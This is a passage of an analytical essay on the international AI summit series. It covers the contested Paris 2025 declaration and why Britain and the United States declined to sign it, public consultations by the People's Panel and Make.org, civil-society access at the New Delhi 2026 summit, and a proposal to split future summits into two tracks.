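Speakers at a workshop on national AI safety institutes called the main summit "a wasted opportunity". They thought AI companies should have presented their safety procedures there for others to criticise. The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due that week, so the summit could easily have made time for this. But CSIS reports that none of the companies presented its framework at the event, and that they launched products there instead.

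Knott asks in the slides how ideas from the side events could get into the agreements that leaders sign. In Paris, those ideas could not have got into the text, because EU governments had approved it by 6 February.

### The leaked statement

Transformer published a complete draft, dated 30 January, in the week before the summit. It set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, better work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there. It also included a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", the only risk the draft named.

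Safety researchers and campaigners were strongly critical. Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Miotti said the text was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Tegmark told the news agency AFP that the draft "fails to even mention these risks", according to Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025).

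In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi complained that the drafters cared more about "market concentration" and "the job market". Unions and digital rights groups had wanted those subjects on the agenda at Bletchley, so the draft did offer them something. Nick Moës, who ran the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, welcomed its proposal for an observatory on AI's energy use, though he also wanted stronger international action on "systemic risks and group-based harms".

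The objections had no visible effect. Transformer found the final statement identical to the leaked draft. The Future of Life Institute had published its recommendations (2024) for the summit the previous November, when there was still time to change the draft, so France knew what safety advocates wanted when it chose a different text.

### JD Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a rapidly growing industry. He criticised Europe's rules on data protection and online content by name, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws"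 on its technology companies.

Vance also argued against safety regulation on grounds that didn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. When a large established company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Organisers of the 2023 open letter had also distrusted companies that helped to write their own rules. But they wanted governments to regulate those companies more strictly, while Vance wanted fewer rules so that start-ups could compete with them.

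Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, thought recent events had undermined this argument. He told Stanford HAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just built a model close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, so safety advocacy could hardly be a way of protecting incumbents. This is only a partial answer, because DeepSeek succeeded when few countries had binding safety requirements for such models, as was the case in early 2025. Stricter rules might still favour companies with large legal departments.

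American business groups and advocates of light regulation were pleased. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the move away from safety a "much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted AI's risks to be central to the next one.

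### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave the British government's reasons, saying that the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Those questions include AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, so the government's objection overlaps with the safety researchers' criticism. The spokesperson did not mention loss of control, although Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

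Britain may also have been following Washington. Bradley had told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if the Americans refused, Britain should "strongly consider" refusing too. That was a former official's advice and doesn't show how ministers decided. A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits both explanations, because it matched the government's stated concern with security and dropped a word the American vice president had just disparaged.

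The United States gave no specific reason for refusing to sign, according to Davies's Euronews report from Paris, *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Vance's speech comes closest to an official explanation, but he was attacking regulation, which the statement would not have imposed. CSIS relays reports that the Americans objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh treats the part about diversity and inclusivity as widespread speculation. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) had reported on 10 February that its sources doubted the United States would sign.

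Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France conceded at most one of these demands, because the statement mentions both the environment and the UN. American pressure probably doesn't explain the missing safety content, because Bouverot's team had been working on the five themes since the summer of 2024, months before the American election.

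Tegmark, whose institute had urged governments not to sign, said afterwards that the text's weakness had "led countries not to sign". That may be partly true of Britain, but nothing in the public record suggests it is true of the United States, whose vice president wanted less attention to safety. Both governments probably refused for their own reasons, not because campaigners had asked them to.

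CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China, and the French Foreign Ministry counted 64 countries and international organisations by May. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign, but doesn't name them.

### What present-harms groups gained

Groups concerned with work, the environment and the concentration of corporate power could cite several new initiatives, but most would fund projects or gather information rather than restrain companies.

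| Initiative | Purpose | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Pay for public-interest projects, including work in more languages, safety tools and protection for children | €400 million at the start; ten governments signed its charter |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Reduce AI's environmental footprint and use AI for environmental goals | France and two UN bodies; nearly 140 partners by May 2025 |
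| Energy observatory | Track how much energy AI uses | International Energy Agency |
| Network of observatories on work | Study AI's effects on jobs and working conditions | National, international and private bodies |
| Beneficial AI for Children Coalition | Write guidelines for systems that affect young people | Paris Peace Forum and everyone.ai, with companies, governments and charities |

Current AI, a foundation based in Paris, was the most substantial of these. It was meant to share data and tools openly to help countries and organisations that depend on a few large companies for their AI. Bouverot had expected governments to provide half its money and industry and philanthropists a quarter each. It launched with about a sixth of the €2.5 billion over five years that Bello's briefing had forecast. Macron also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, more than 270 times the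 foundation's initial budget, though that money was mostly for commercial infrastructure, while the foundation's was for projects in the public interest.

Environmental work was new to the summits, and the leaders' statement presented Paris as the first to discuss AI and energy. On 11 February, Sarah Myers West of AI Now gave the opening keynote of an official forum on sustainable AI at the French Ministry of Ecological Transition, according to the ministry's *Forum pour l'IA durable*. She had the kind of official platform that safety researchers lacked. But she was due to speak at 9.30 a.m., half an hour before the leaders' plenary began at the Grand Palais, so few heads of government can have heard her.

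Smaller groups also had a chance to show their work. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), a French organisation that convenes governments, companies and charities, chose 50 "AI for good" projects from 770 submissions and brought them to the Grand Palais. They included tools to help visually impaired people, prevent online violence and protect labour rights. This gave useful publicity to practical work and suited a host who wanted to present AI as an opportunity.

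### Why many of them were disappointed

AI Now's directors thought the summit had been meant to challenge the hype around AI and offer a vision based on the public interest, but that a "false urgency" about an international AI race threatened to eclipse that vision. They believed industry and governments were setting the terms of the race in private conversations outside the summit. The directors attended the summit and Myers West gave a keynote, but this did not give them access to those conversations.

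Others criticised the statement for its vagueness. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, told Euronews that it didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He also wanted more discussion of fair access to computing power and digital infrastructure for countries in the Global South. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique blamed the number of governments involved, since a text that all of them can accept tends to have little substance. She said signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights, but she was more hopeful about the energy observatory.

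An observatory can still be useful. Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's climate impact at the company Hugging Face, explained before the summit that developers often don't reveal how long they trained a model, and data centres don't report how much energy their chips use. Researchers need both figures to estimate emissions reliably. But an observatory can only publish what companies disclose, and the summit did not require any disclosure.

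Present-harms groups may also have lost ground on regulation that week. Zvi noted that the EU was withdrawing a planned AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. The Commission made that decision through its own procedures, so it can't be attributed to the summit, but it suggests that political attention had moved away from both groups' concerns. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on severe risk, observed that discussion of current harms at the summit was "also notably muted".

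### Abandoned work or a useful correction

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Paris interrupted a process that was just starting to work. Governments could have examined Bengio's report and the companies' safety frameworks there. He argues that they dropped the subject at a bad moment, when the heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within a few years and competition between countries was making cooperation harder. Transformer's second article agrees, and calls severe AI risk a collective action problem because each country gains by moving fast and only an international agreement can slow them all.

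Others argued that the previous summits had given a speculative danger too much attention. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) makes this argument most directly, calling the threat of AI escaping human control far-fetched and a distraction from "real and urgent risks". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the summit's declaration, because their signatures would have helped to marginalise such fears for good. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a digital trade initiative, also judged the summit a success for ending Bletchley's focus on risk.

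MacCarthy is closer to the safety researchers than his title suggests. The risks he considers real include disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and AI helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. He wants government institutes to keep testing models for these risks and to test for bias too. Bengio's team and the evaluators behind the Seoul commitments have spent much of their effort on the same kinds of misuse, so their main disagreement with him is about loss of control.

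The evidence in February 2025 was consistent with either view on that question. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, made the practical point in favour of dropping the subject that talk of existential harm often gives policymakers nothing specific to do. This was a fair criticism of much of the rhetoric, but the Seoul commitments had already turned the concern into specific tasks, such as setting thresholds and testing models against them.

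MacCarthy's defence is weaker on the other dangers. He describes Paris as a "refocus on assessing and mitigating genuine AI risks", but the leaders' statement doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of models. His main evidence for a refocus is that Britain renamed its institute, which was not a decision of the summit. France could have left out loss of control and still asked governments to act on misuse, for which there was much firmer evidence.

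The critics disagreed about what to do next. Tegmark wanted the following summit, in India, to "reset the conversation". Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to restore Bletchley's aims there, because combining extreme risk with inclusion, growth and existing harms would increase tension between the groups and produce weak results on every topic. He preferred a separate process on security for the countries with the most advanced AI. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

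## Two public consultations and what became of them

Almost everyone who argued over the Paris statement worked for a government, a company, a university or a campaign group. Two public consultations tried to include people from outside these institutions. During the week of the Bletchley summit, a British campaign group convened a small panel of members of the public. A year later, a coalition of mostly French organisations invited anyone to submit ideas online for the Paris summit. Both groups published their participants' requests, which can be compared with what governments did.

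### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The British panel met at the AI Fringe, the public programme that ran in London alongside the Bletchley summit. In its report on the week, AI Fringe (2023) stresses that the programme was separate from the official event. The programme aimed to bring together views from industry, civil society and academia, and to give a platform to communities that earlier discussions had left out. Businesses also helped to produce the report, as its editorial team included the AI company Faculty and the communications consultancy Milltown Partners alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data.

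Connected by Data, which had also helped coordinate the open letter to Sunak, organised the People's Panel on AI. Its project page, *People's Panel on AI*, lists the Mozilla Foundation among the panel's supporters. The organisers chose members from across England by lottery. Such lotteries usually involve inviting people at random and then choosing among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, background and similar respects. Eleven people completed the process, which took more than 30 hours.

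On the panel's fourth day, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), members began at an AI Fringe session on the future of work and then moved to another venue to deliberate. There they watched a recording of the roundtable chairs' reports from Bletchley, so they followed the summit through the public livestream.

The People's Panel on AI presented its recommendations on 3 November, a day after the summit ended and two days after governments published the Bletchley Declaration. Its first recommendation, recorded in Tim Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), was for a "global governing body for AI" that would include citizens. The recommendations came too late to change anything at Bletchley, so the panel could only hope to influence British policy or a later summit.

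### What eleven people can represent

A lottery reaches people who would never write to a minister or attend a conference on AI. Unlike people answering an opinion poll, they also get time to question experts and change their minds. But a panel of eleven is very small. If one person in ten holds a view, a random group of eleven has about a 31% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9 to the power of 11). Balancing the group by age or region doesn't solve this, because people of the same age and region disagree. The panel's conclusions are therefore good evidence of what some ordinary people think after a week of study, but not of what the English public thinks.

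Connected by Data, which organised the panel, also had a stake in the result, because it campaigns for the kind of say that the panel's first recommendation would give citizens. This doesn't show that its staff steered the panel. Members may well have come to value deliberation after a week of it, and one told the organisers, "I would like to think we can continue this process." Still, a convener with a known position should let somebody else examine its methods, and Connected by Data did publish an independent evaluation of the panel.

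Even a well-run panel has no effect unless someone with power acts on its conclusions. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data reported one outside reference to the panel in its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), from the charity Global Action Plan's write-up of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to send in any others. By the following February, two panel members, Janet and Sharif, had spoken at a digital ethics conference run by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, according to Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). The organisers had also written a policy brief on involving the public in AI policymaking.

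The closest thing to an official response came in March 2024. *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), a presentation at the AI UK conference, lists contributors from the panel, Connected by Data, the Alan Turing Institute and DSIT, the government department that had organised Bletchley. Someone from the department had evidently heard the panel's case, but the government does not seem to have accepted any of the panel's recommendations, or rejected any with reasons.

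When the UK government described public involvement before the Bletchley summit, it pointed to its "extensive public consultation" on the AI regulation white paper. That consultation was about domestic rules and opened before Sunak announced the summit.

Researchers took more interest in the panel as a method, and its main legacy was probably to show others how to run one. A later British project, Public Voices in AI, used it as an example of "meaningful public inclusion", according to UKAIRS, a British academic website. The project also surveyed more than 3,500 members of the public and more than 4,000 AI researchers.

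### The consultation before Paris

The Paris consultation had more official standing. Its organisers were The Future Society, the consultation platform Make.org, the university Sciences Po, the AI and Society Institute and the French Digital Council, which advises the government. They worked in partnership with the summit, with support from companies including the insurer AXA. They held an online consultation open to everyone and a separate one for experts.

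The online part ran from mid-September to 4 November 2024 and asked one question, which is also the title of the final report: *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). Participants could submit proposals and vote for or against other people's, or mark themselves neutral. The report counts 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502. About 90% of the proposals came from people taking part as ordinary citizens, and the rest from academics and civil society.

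The organisers then put proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour into a "consensus zone", and those with less support and more than 15% against into a "controversy zone". Within each zone they set stricter limits to find the clearest cases, and grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

Four ideas came out on top, according to Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, the online results page:

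- Monitor the spread of AI and define its role in society better (86% in favour).
- Harmonise ethics and global governance (85%).
- Use AI to safeguard democracies (84%).
- Strengthen the law on how people use AI (81%).

Three of the four are about controlling AI, although the question asked people to think of uses for it. Participants suggested plenty of uses and liked some of them, including medical diagnosis and predicting natural disasters. But they were split on the most common suggestion, using AI to simplify administrative procedures. It appeared in 56 proposals, one of which drew 43% in favour and 43% against. A proposal to stop using AI altogether had slightly more support, with 49% in favour and 39% against.

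The most popular idea also touched on the subject that France had left off its programme. It combined 34 proposals, and the report's description begins with keeping AI "under human control to prevent abuses and potential loss of control". One line reads "control AI before it controls us". Safety-focused researchers could reasonably cite this, but not as 86% support for their own agenda, because the same group of proposals also covered keeping human contact in schools and social life, and stopping AI from interfering in human decisions. Voters may have had any of these in mind. The result does show that worry about losing control extended beyond specialists when Bouverot said, shortly before the summit, that there was no evidence of that risk.

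The votes are more useful than the report's commentary. After each theme, the report adds a "prospective synthesis" that the participants did not write. One repeats the French AI Commission's advice to avoid both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and its proposal for a €10 billion investment fund. Another cites GPT-5 as current technology, nine months before OpenAI released it.

### Who answers an online consultation

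The participants had heard about the consultation and cared enough to take part, rather than being chosen by lottery, and their ages show some of the effect. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population in the organisers' comparison. People aged 25 to 44, many of whom will work with AI for decades, cast 18% of the votes but make up 29% of the population. Men and women were more evenly balanced, at 50% and 46%.

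The published breakdown doesn't cover occupation, education or income, which may matter more. A different consultation, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, shows how unrepresentative such consultations can be. Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of its 6,122 respondents and manual workers 0.4%. The council acknowledged this "community bias" and concluded that future conversations could not take place only online. The Paris consultation may have been less skewed, but its large number of participants doesn't rule out the problem, since adding more people of the same kind doesn't correct the bias.

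The format also limited what the votes could show. Each participant voted about ten times on average, out of some 500 proposals, so hardly anyone can have compared them all. Voters also did not have to choose between proposals, so someone could support strict new laws, free AI for everyone and a smaller environmental footprint without saying which should come first or who would pay. An idea with 86% support was widely acceptable but not necessarily anyone's priority. Each proposal received roughly 240 votes, so even in a random sample its result would be uncertain by about six percentage points.

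The results don't support the common suspicion that a sponsor gets the answers it paid for. A proposal to train people to use AI at work, posted under the name of the sponsor Axa, was among the most controversial, with 45% in favour and 38% against.

The Future Society ran the expert part of the consultation. It reports talking to more than 200 people from universities, non-profits, trade unions and scientific bodies on five continents, though some participants describe them as 200 organisations. It asked them how governments could put ideas into practice, a more useful question for a summit than the one put to the public. But an open invitation attracts organisations that have staff to spare and something to promote. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data, contributed advice on auditing, which may well be right but was predictable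 given its work. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* says the final report highlighted the need for oversight mechanisms, an area where OpenMined's own expertise had "proven invaluable".

### What Paris delivered

The Future Society called the exercise a "landmark consultation process" that set a new standard for inclusive policymaking. It led the expert discussions, summarised the participants' priorities and later judged the summit's results against them. It also advocated stronger international action on AI and had its own views on what Paris should do. The table below sets the experts' requests beside what governments announced, so it doesn't rely on the organisation's verdict.

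| Priority | What the experts wanted | Closest result in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | International scientific cooperation on AI risks; a real role for civil society and the Global South | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |
| Shared safety standards | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | A sentence noting the companies' earlier promises |
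| Education and work | A global programme on AI education and critical thinking; an international task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on work |
| Environment | A public ranking of models by sustainability; mandatory efficiency standards | An energy observatory and a voluntary coalition |
| Public interest | AI for healthcare, climate action and fighting disinformation | Current AI, the new foundation for public-interest projects |

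Governments followed the experts' recommendations most closely when these called for money or information, and least closely when they called for companies to meet a standard. The matches are weak evidence that the consultation influenced the Paris summit, because work and public interest AI were already two of France's five themes when the consultation opened. Participants were partly recommending what the host had already planned.

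The outcome for the safety standards is more revealing, because governments had strong reasons to include them. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and ministers had promised to work on shared thresholds. A report card would have required no new treaty, only someone to compare the frameworks with the promises, as the Midas Project did that month without any official role. France had decided not to ask companies for new commitments, and the consultation did not change that decision.

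On 11 February, The Future Society, Connected by Data and several other groups held an official side event called "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society". The Paris statement was already settled, so the discussion could only affect the next summit. In April, Renaissance Numérique (2025), another of the organisers, published a survey that built on three concerns from the consultation: risk thresholds, holding companies to their commitments and including civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found agreement among some observers that Paris had made more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that any of them would win.

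### The demand for a global body

Both consultations asked for some form of world authority on AI, so this demand can be followed all the way to an official text.

The People's Panel wanted a governing body. A year later, 20 of the accepted proposals to the Paris consultation were about harmonising ethics and global governance, an idea that 85% of voters supported. Participants imagined a global or European ethics committee that could set a common framework, technical standards or "even regulations", as countries have done for human rights and genetics. They also wanted regular reports on AI like the IPCC's, and a commitment involving governments, civil society, academia and the large AI companies.

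The demand had weakened by the time it reached the summit. The experts called for "International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks", which can inform regulators but can't set rules, and for better ways for civil society and the Global South to take part. The leaders' statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, goes no further. It recognises the need for inclusive dialogue on AI governance and reaffirms a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. It creates no body with authority over governments or companies, and no seat for citizens.

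The consultation probably did not lead to the UN scientific panel, although the panel resembles the IPCC-style reports that participants wanted. Governments had agreed to both projects in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, within a week of the consultation's opening. The leaders in Paris were repeating a decision made before nearly all the votes were cast. Some participants were also asking for something that already existed. Bengio's team had published its interim report four months before the consultation began, though few of these participants can have heard of it.

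### No duty to reply

The French organisers had promised to analyse the results and submit them to the summit's working groups, and they published their report eleven weeks before the summit. On 9 December they presented the findings at the OECD's headquarters in Paris to more than 100 people from governments, companies and other organisations. The findings came early enough to influence the summit's statement, unlike the British panel's recommendations. But the working groups did not have to say which ideas they had accepted or why they had rejected others. Bouverot thanked the participants and said she was glad they were calling for action, since that was the aim of the summit, but she did not commit France to any particular proposal.

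Publishing a reply would have taken the French government little effort. Officials could have written that they left out a report card because companies already had enough commitments, or that 34 proposals about human control were too vague to act on. Critics could then have disputed those reasons. Without a reply, nobody outside the working groups can tell whether officials rejected a proposal after considering it or never read it.

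Later plans address self-selection better than they address this problem. A coalition launched at the Paris summit intends to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, chosen to match their country's population by age, gender and education, according to Democracy Without Borders. Britain, France and Switzerland have joined. The plan would combine the balanced selection of the British panel with the scale of the French consultation, though it would average fewer than 100 people per country, a small sample of each.

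The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* pays more attention to what happens after a consultation. It proposes making public participation a permanent part of AI governance and connecting citizens' discussions directly to global meetings, on the grounds that policies made without the people they affect will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. Each summit has a new host, which chooses its own procedures, so every host would have to agree to receive the citizens' conclusions and respond to them before its officials began drafting.

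## New Delhi 2026 and the preparations for Geneva

India let the public into the summit itself. Officially, 600,000 people attended, 4,000 times the number at Bletchley. Most probably came for the India AI Impact Expo, an exhibition at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi, where more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries showed uses of AI in health care, farming, education and industry. The government kept the event open for an extra day because demand was so high.

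Delegations came from more than 100 countries and included over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. The politicians met separately on 19 February, in a Leaders' Plenary with representatives of international bodies. At a CEO Roundtable that evening, company executives and government leaders discussed investment, research and the deployment of AI. The executives in New Delhi included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sundar Pichai of Google. The organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, even to people who had registered for that day, because Narendra Modi, the prime minister, was visiting.

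The public took part in one official exercise on responsible AI, a pledge campaign run by the government and Intel India. It collected 250,946 pledges in 24 hours, against a target of 5,000, and set a Guinness World Record. But a pledge to use AI responsibly isn't evidence of what the signer wants the government to do.

A critic in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argued that the CEO Roundtable and the plenary put multinational companies on a par with sovereign governments, while civil society, labour leaders and human rights defenders had no platform of the same rank. The complaint is fair, and India did give executives a named event of their own, but companies had already joined government sessions at earlier summits. Ten took part in the restricted session on model testing at Bletchley, and several joined the leaders' video call in Seoul.

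### Seven working groups

India built the official programme around three "sutras", or guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Under them, the government set up seven working groups, which it called "chakras". The safety group was called "Safe and trusted AI". The other six covered science, people's skills, social inclusion, wider access to AI resources, the use of AI for growth and the public good, and ways to make AI more resilient, innovative and efficient.

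A public consultation on the summit had opened by June 2025, eight months beforehand, so outsiders again had a chance to comment early. One of the summit's seven groups covered safety, compared with one of five themes in Paris. That group's title also paired safety with trust, the heading France had used for both malicious use and discrimination. Organizations concerned with present harms could find their subjects in at least three other groups, on inclusion, human capital and access to resources, though these titles describe goals to promote rather than harms to prevent.

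The official programme also included a research symposium on 18 February, with the technology institute IIIT Hyderabad as its academic partner. It covered national AI infrastructure, obstacles to adoption, research breakthroughs and policy priorities. The second *International AI Safety Report* had come out two weeks earlier, so participants could have raised its findings there.

### Paying for experts to attend

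For a small organisation in Africa or Latin America, the price of a flight can be as much of a barrier as the lack of an invitation. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, tried to address this in New Delhi with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Their joint programme supported travel for four dozen academic and civil society experts from the "Global Majority" (the countries outside the rich West, where most people live), according to the Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

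On 16 February the programme held a forum for close to 300 academics and civil society participants. The next day more than 400 people came to a public meeting that also included governments, companies, standards bodies and international organisations. The summit recognised this meeting as an official satellite event. Participants discussed safety frameworks and the capacity to test AI systems as well as human rights and accountability, so the programme covered concerns of both safety-focused researchers and present-harms groups.

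The organisers had spent months preparing, with events in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Barcelona and Geneva, and a full day on AI safety in New Delhi. They drew on all of these to write a document of reflections and recommendations. This was more preparation than most outside groups managed before earlier summits, and it included people from regions that had few places at Bletchley.

Both days fell before the leaders met on 19 February, but the declaration had been almost final since 10 February. Anything the experts said at these events therefore came about a week too late to change it. The earlier events could have influenced the negotiators, but no public record connects them to any wording in the declaration.

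Travel money therefore paid for people to attend and speak at events alongside the summit. That still has some value, because officials and company staff came to the second day, and experts who met them there may later be heard on national policy. The Global Network Initiative has since gathered more than 80 endorsements from organisations and individuals for an open letter asking governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance.

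### AI Now's question about attending at all

A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) asked civil society groups, "Should we even engage?" in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute paper. The institute had already sent people to the Bletchley and Paris summits.

They argue against attending mainly because the important decisions happen elsewhere. They think campaigns against AI companies are most effective at the national level, or at the very local level in disputes over data centres, so a week at a summit may take time from better work. They call the summits' organisation opaque and many of the channels for participation box-ticking. They also think that governments give the public an illusion of progress when they celebrate voluntary promises, while companies carry on as before. In their view, those promises cover a narrow range of future risks and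 neglect labour, competition and children's safety online.

The history of the summits partly supports the preference for national politics, since the binding rules on frontier developers came from California and the European Union rather than the summits. But the summits had some bearing on California's rules, because the state's academic advisers cited the scientific report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley.

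Deshmukh and colleagues also claim that the second day of each summit has "consistently" gone to closed conversations between governments and industry, with only a "vanishingly small minority" of civil society present. This describes Bletchley well, but not Seoul, where the leaders and companies met on the first day and civil society joined the ministers on the second. In Paris the leaders did meet on the second day, but well-known researchers were with them, and civil society groups held official side events at the same time. The New Delhi plenary took place on the fourth day. Their underlying complaint still holds, however, because every summit has had a restricted session that companies could get into more easily than charities or unions.

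The paper favors engaging with the summits, for reasons that have little to do with declarations. A summit draws attention to a theme, and critics can use that attention to argue for a different one. The British summit, the paper notes, put existential risk first and provoked a heated debate about existing harms. France's interest in AI for the public good gave campaigners an opening to argue that such projects would fail unless governments also dealt with the market power of the largest companies. The paper admits that critics compete for attention on unequal terms. Its authors remember news coverage of Paris as mostly about President Macron's boasts for French AI companies.

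Deshmukh and colleagues wanted campaigners in New Delhi to test two of India's claims. India presented itself as a leader of the Global South, but the researchers think many governments there are competing to offer companies their populations as customers and sources of data. The same countries also supply the AI industry with land, water, minerals, and workers who label data and moderate content. A promise of AI in more languages could therefore mean either support for local alternatives or a larger market for the products that already dominate.

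India also claimed to offer a "third way" between American and Chinese approaches, based on public digital systems such as its identity scheme, Aadhaar, and its payments network, UPI. The paper treats these systems as a warning. Automated welfare decisions have shut some people out of benefits with little accountability, and two companies, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate payments on a network that was meant to be open. The paper predicted the same ambiguity in the working group on democratising AI resources, which could either challenge the concentration of computing power or settle for giving more people access to a chatbot.

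The organisers of the travel programme took a more hopeful view of the summit. They called it an important milestone for their work and found that governments and companies would come to a meeting on safety and rights. They were describing their own programme, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Their account of whether outsiders could hold a serious discussion of governance in New Delhi is compatible with AI Now's, which is about whether anybody with power had to act on it.

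### Why the United States endorsed this declaration

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. On a favourable reading, India achieved a broader consensus. A non-binding text is useful mainly as evidence of what governments can agree on, and it is weak evidence without the country that has the most advanced AI companies.

The declaration contains no rule that a developer could break, but that can't be the whole reason the United States signed it. The Paris statement did not bind any company either, and the United States refused to sign it. The reported American objections in Paris were to other things, including multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment.

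The American position on AI does not seem to have softened between the two summits. Tech Policy Press reported that the US delegation arrived with an agenda of "domination" and treated AI as a race against China. Relations with India may have mattered more in the decision to endorse the declaration. The two countries had recently agreed a trade deal, which members of an Indian opposition party's youth wing protested against inside the venue on 20 February, and endorsing a declaration with no obligations was an easy courtesy. The two readings are also compatible, since many governments can more easily accept a text that requires little of them.

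### What companies promised in New Delhi

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, announced a separate set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies and Indian model developers. The companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments have better evidence on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings.

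These promises are much milder than the Seoul commitments, since none would require a company to withhold a model. They are closer to what groups focused on present harms had asked for. A system that works badly in Hindi or Swahili can harm people now, and researchers who study employment often lack data on how people use AI. But the companies hold the raw data and decide how to aggregate it. Better testing in more languages also helps companies sell their products in more countries, which was AI Now's worry about linguistic diversity.

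Other announcements were about money. Microsoft, for example, said it was on track to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to lower-income countries.

### A proposal for two tracks

By the New Delhi summit, the agenda ranged from farming to biological weapons, and each new host could change the emphasis. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had proposed to address this by splitting the series into a small track on the governance of advanced AI and a broad track on how AI can serve the public interest.

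| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety and governance of the most capable systems | Public benefits of advanced AI and its wider effects on society |
| Countries | A core group that meets set criteria | A wider group invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee |
| Companies | Leading developers, possibly as observers | Open to a wider range of participants |
| Who sets the agenda | The core countries, with expert input | The host |

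A country might qualify for the first track by having advanced AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, a concentration of experts, or regulation that is in force or on the way. The memo names 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Members would choose hosts two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika" so that each summit followed up on the last. Any political declaration would focus on the first track.

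The memo has 30 authors, not all of whom agree with every recommendation, according to a note. They include Yoshua Bengio, several researchers at Oxford, Chinese academics, staff of the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two employees of Google DeepMind. None works for a trade union or a group concerned mainly with present harms. Most of the authors study the subject that the first track would protect, and Google DeepMind would be an obvious candidate for a place in it.

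Under the memo's proposal, the core countries would decide what the first track discussed, so a host like France could no longer drop loss of control from the agenda. This would guarantee safety-focused researchers that their subject was discussed, but not that they could attend. The memo argues that leading companies are crucial because they build the systems, but for independent researchers it promises only that the agenda committee would take "expert input". A charity that tests models for dangerous abilities could be excluded from meetings that the developers of those models attended as observers.

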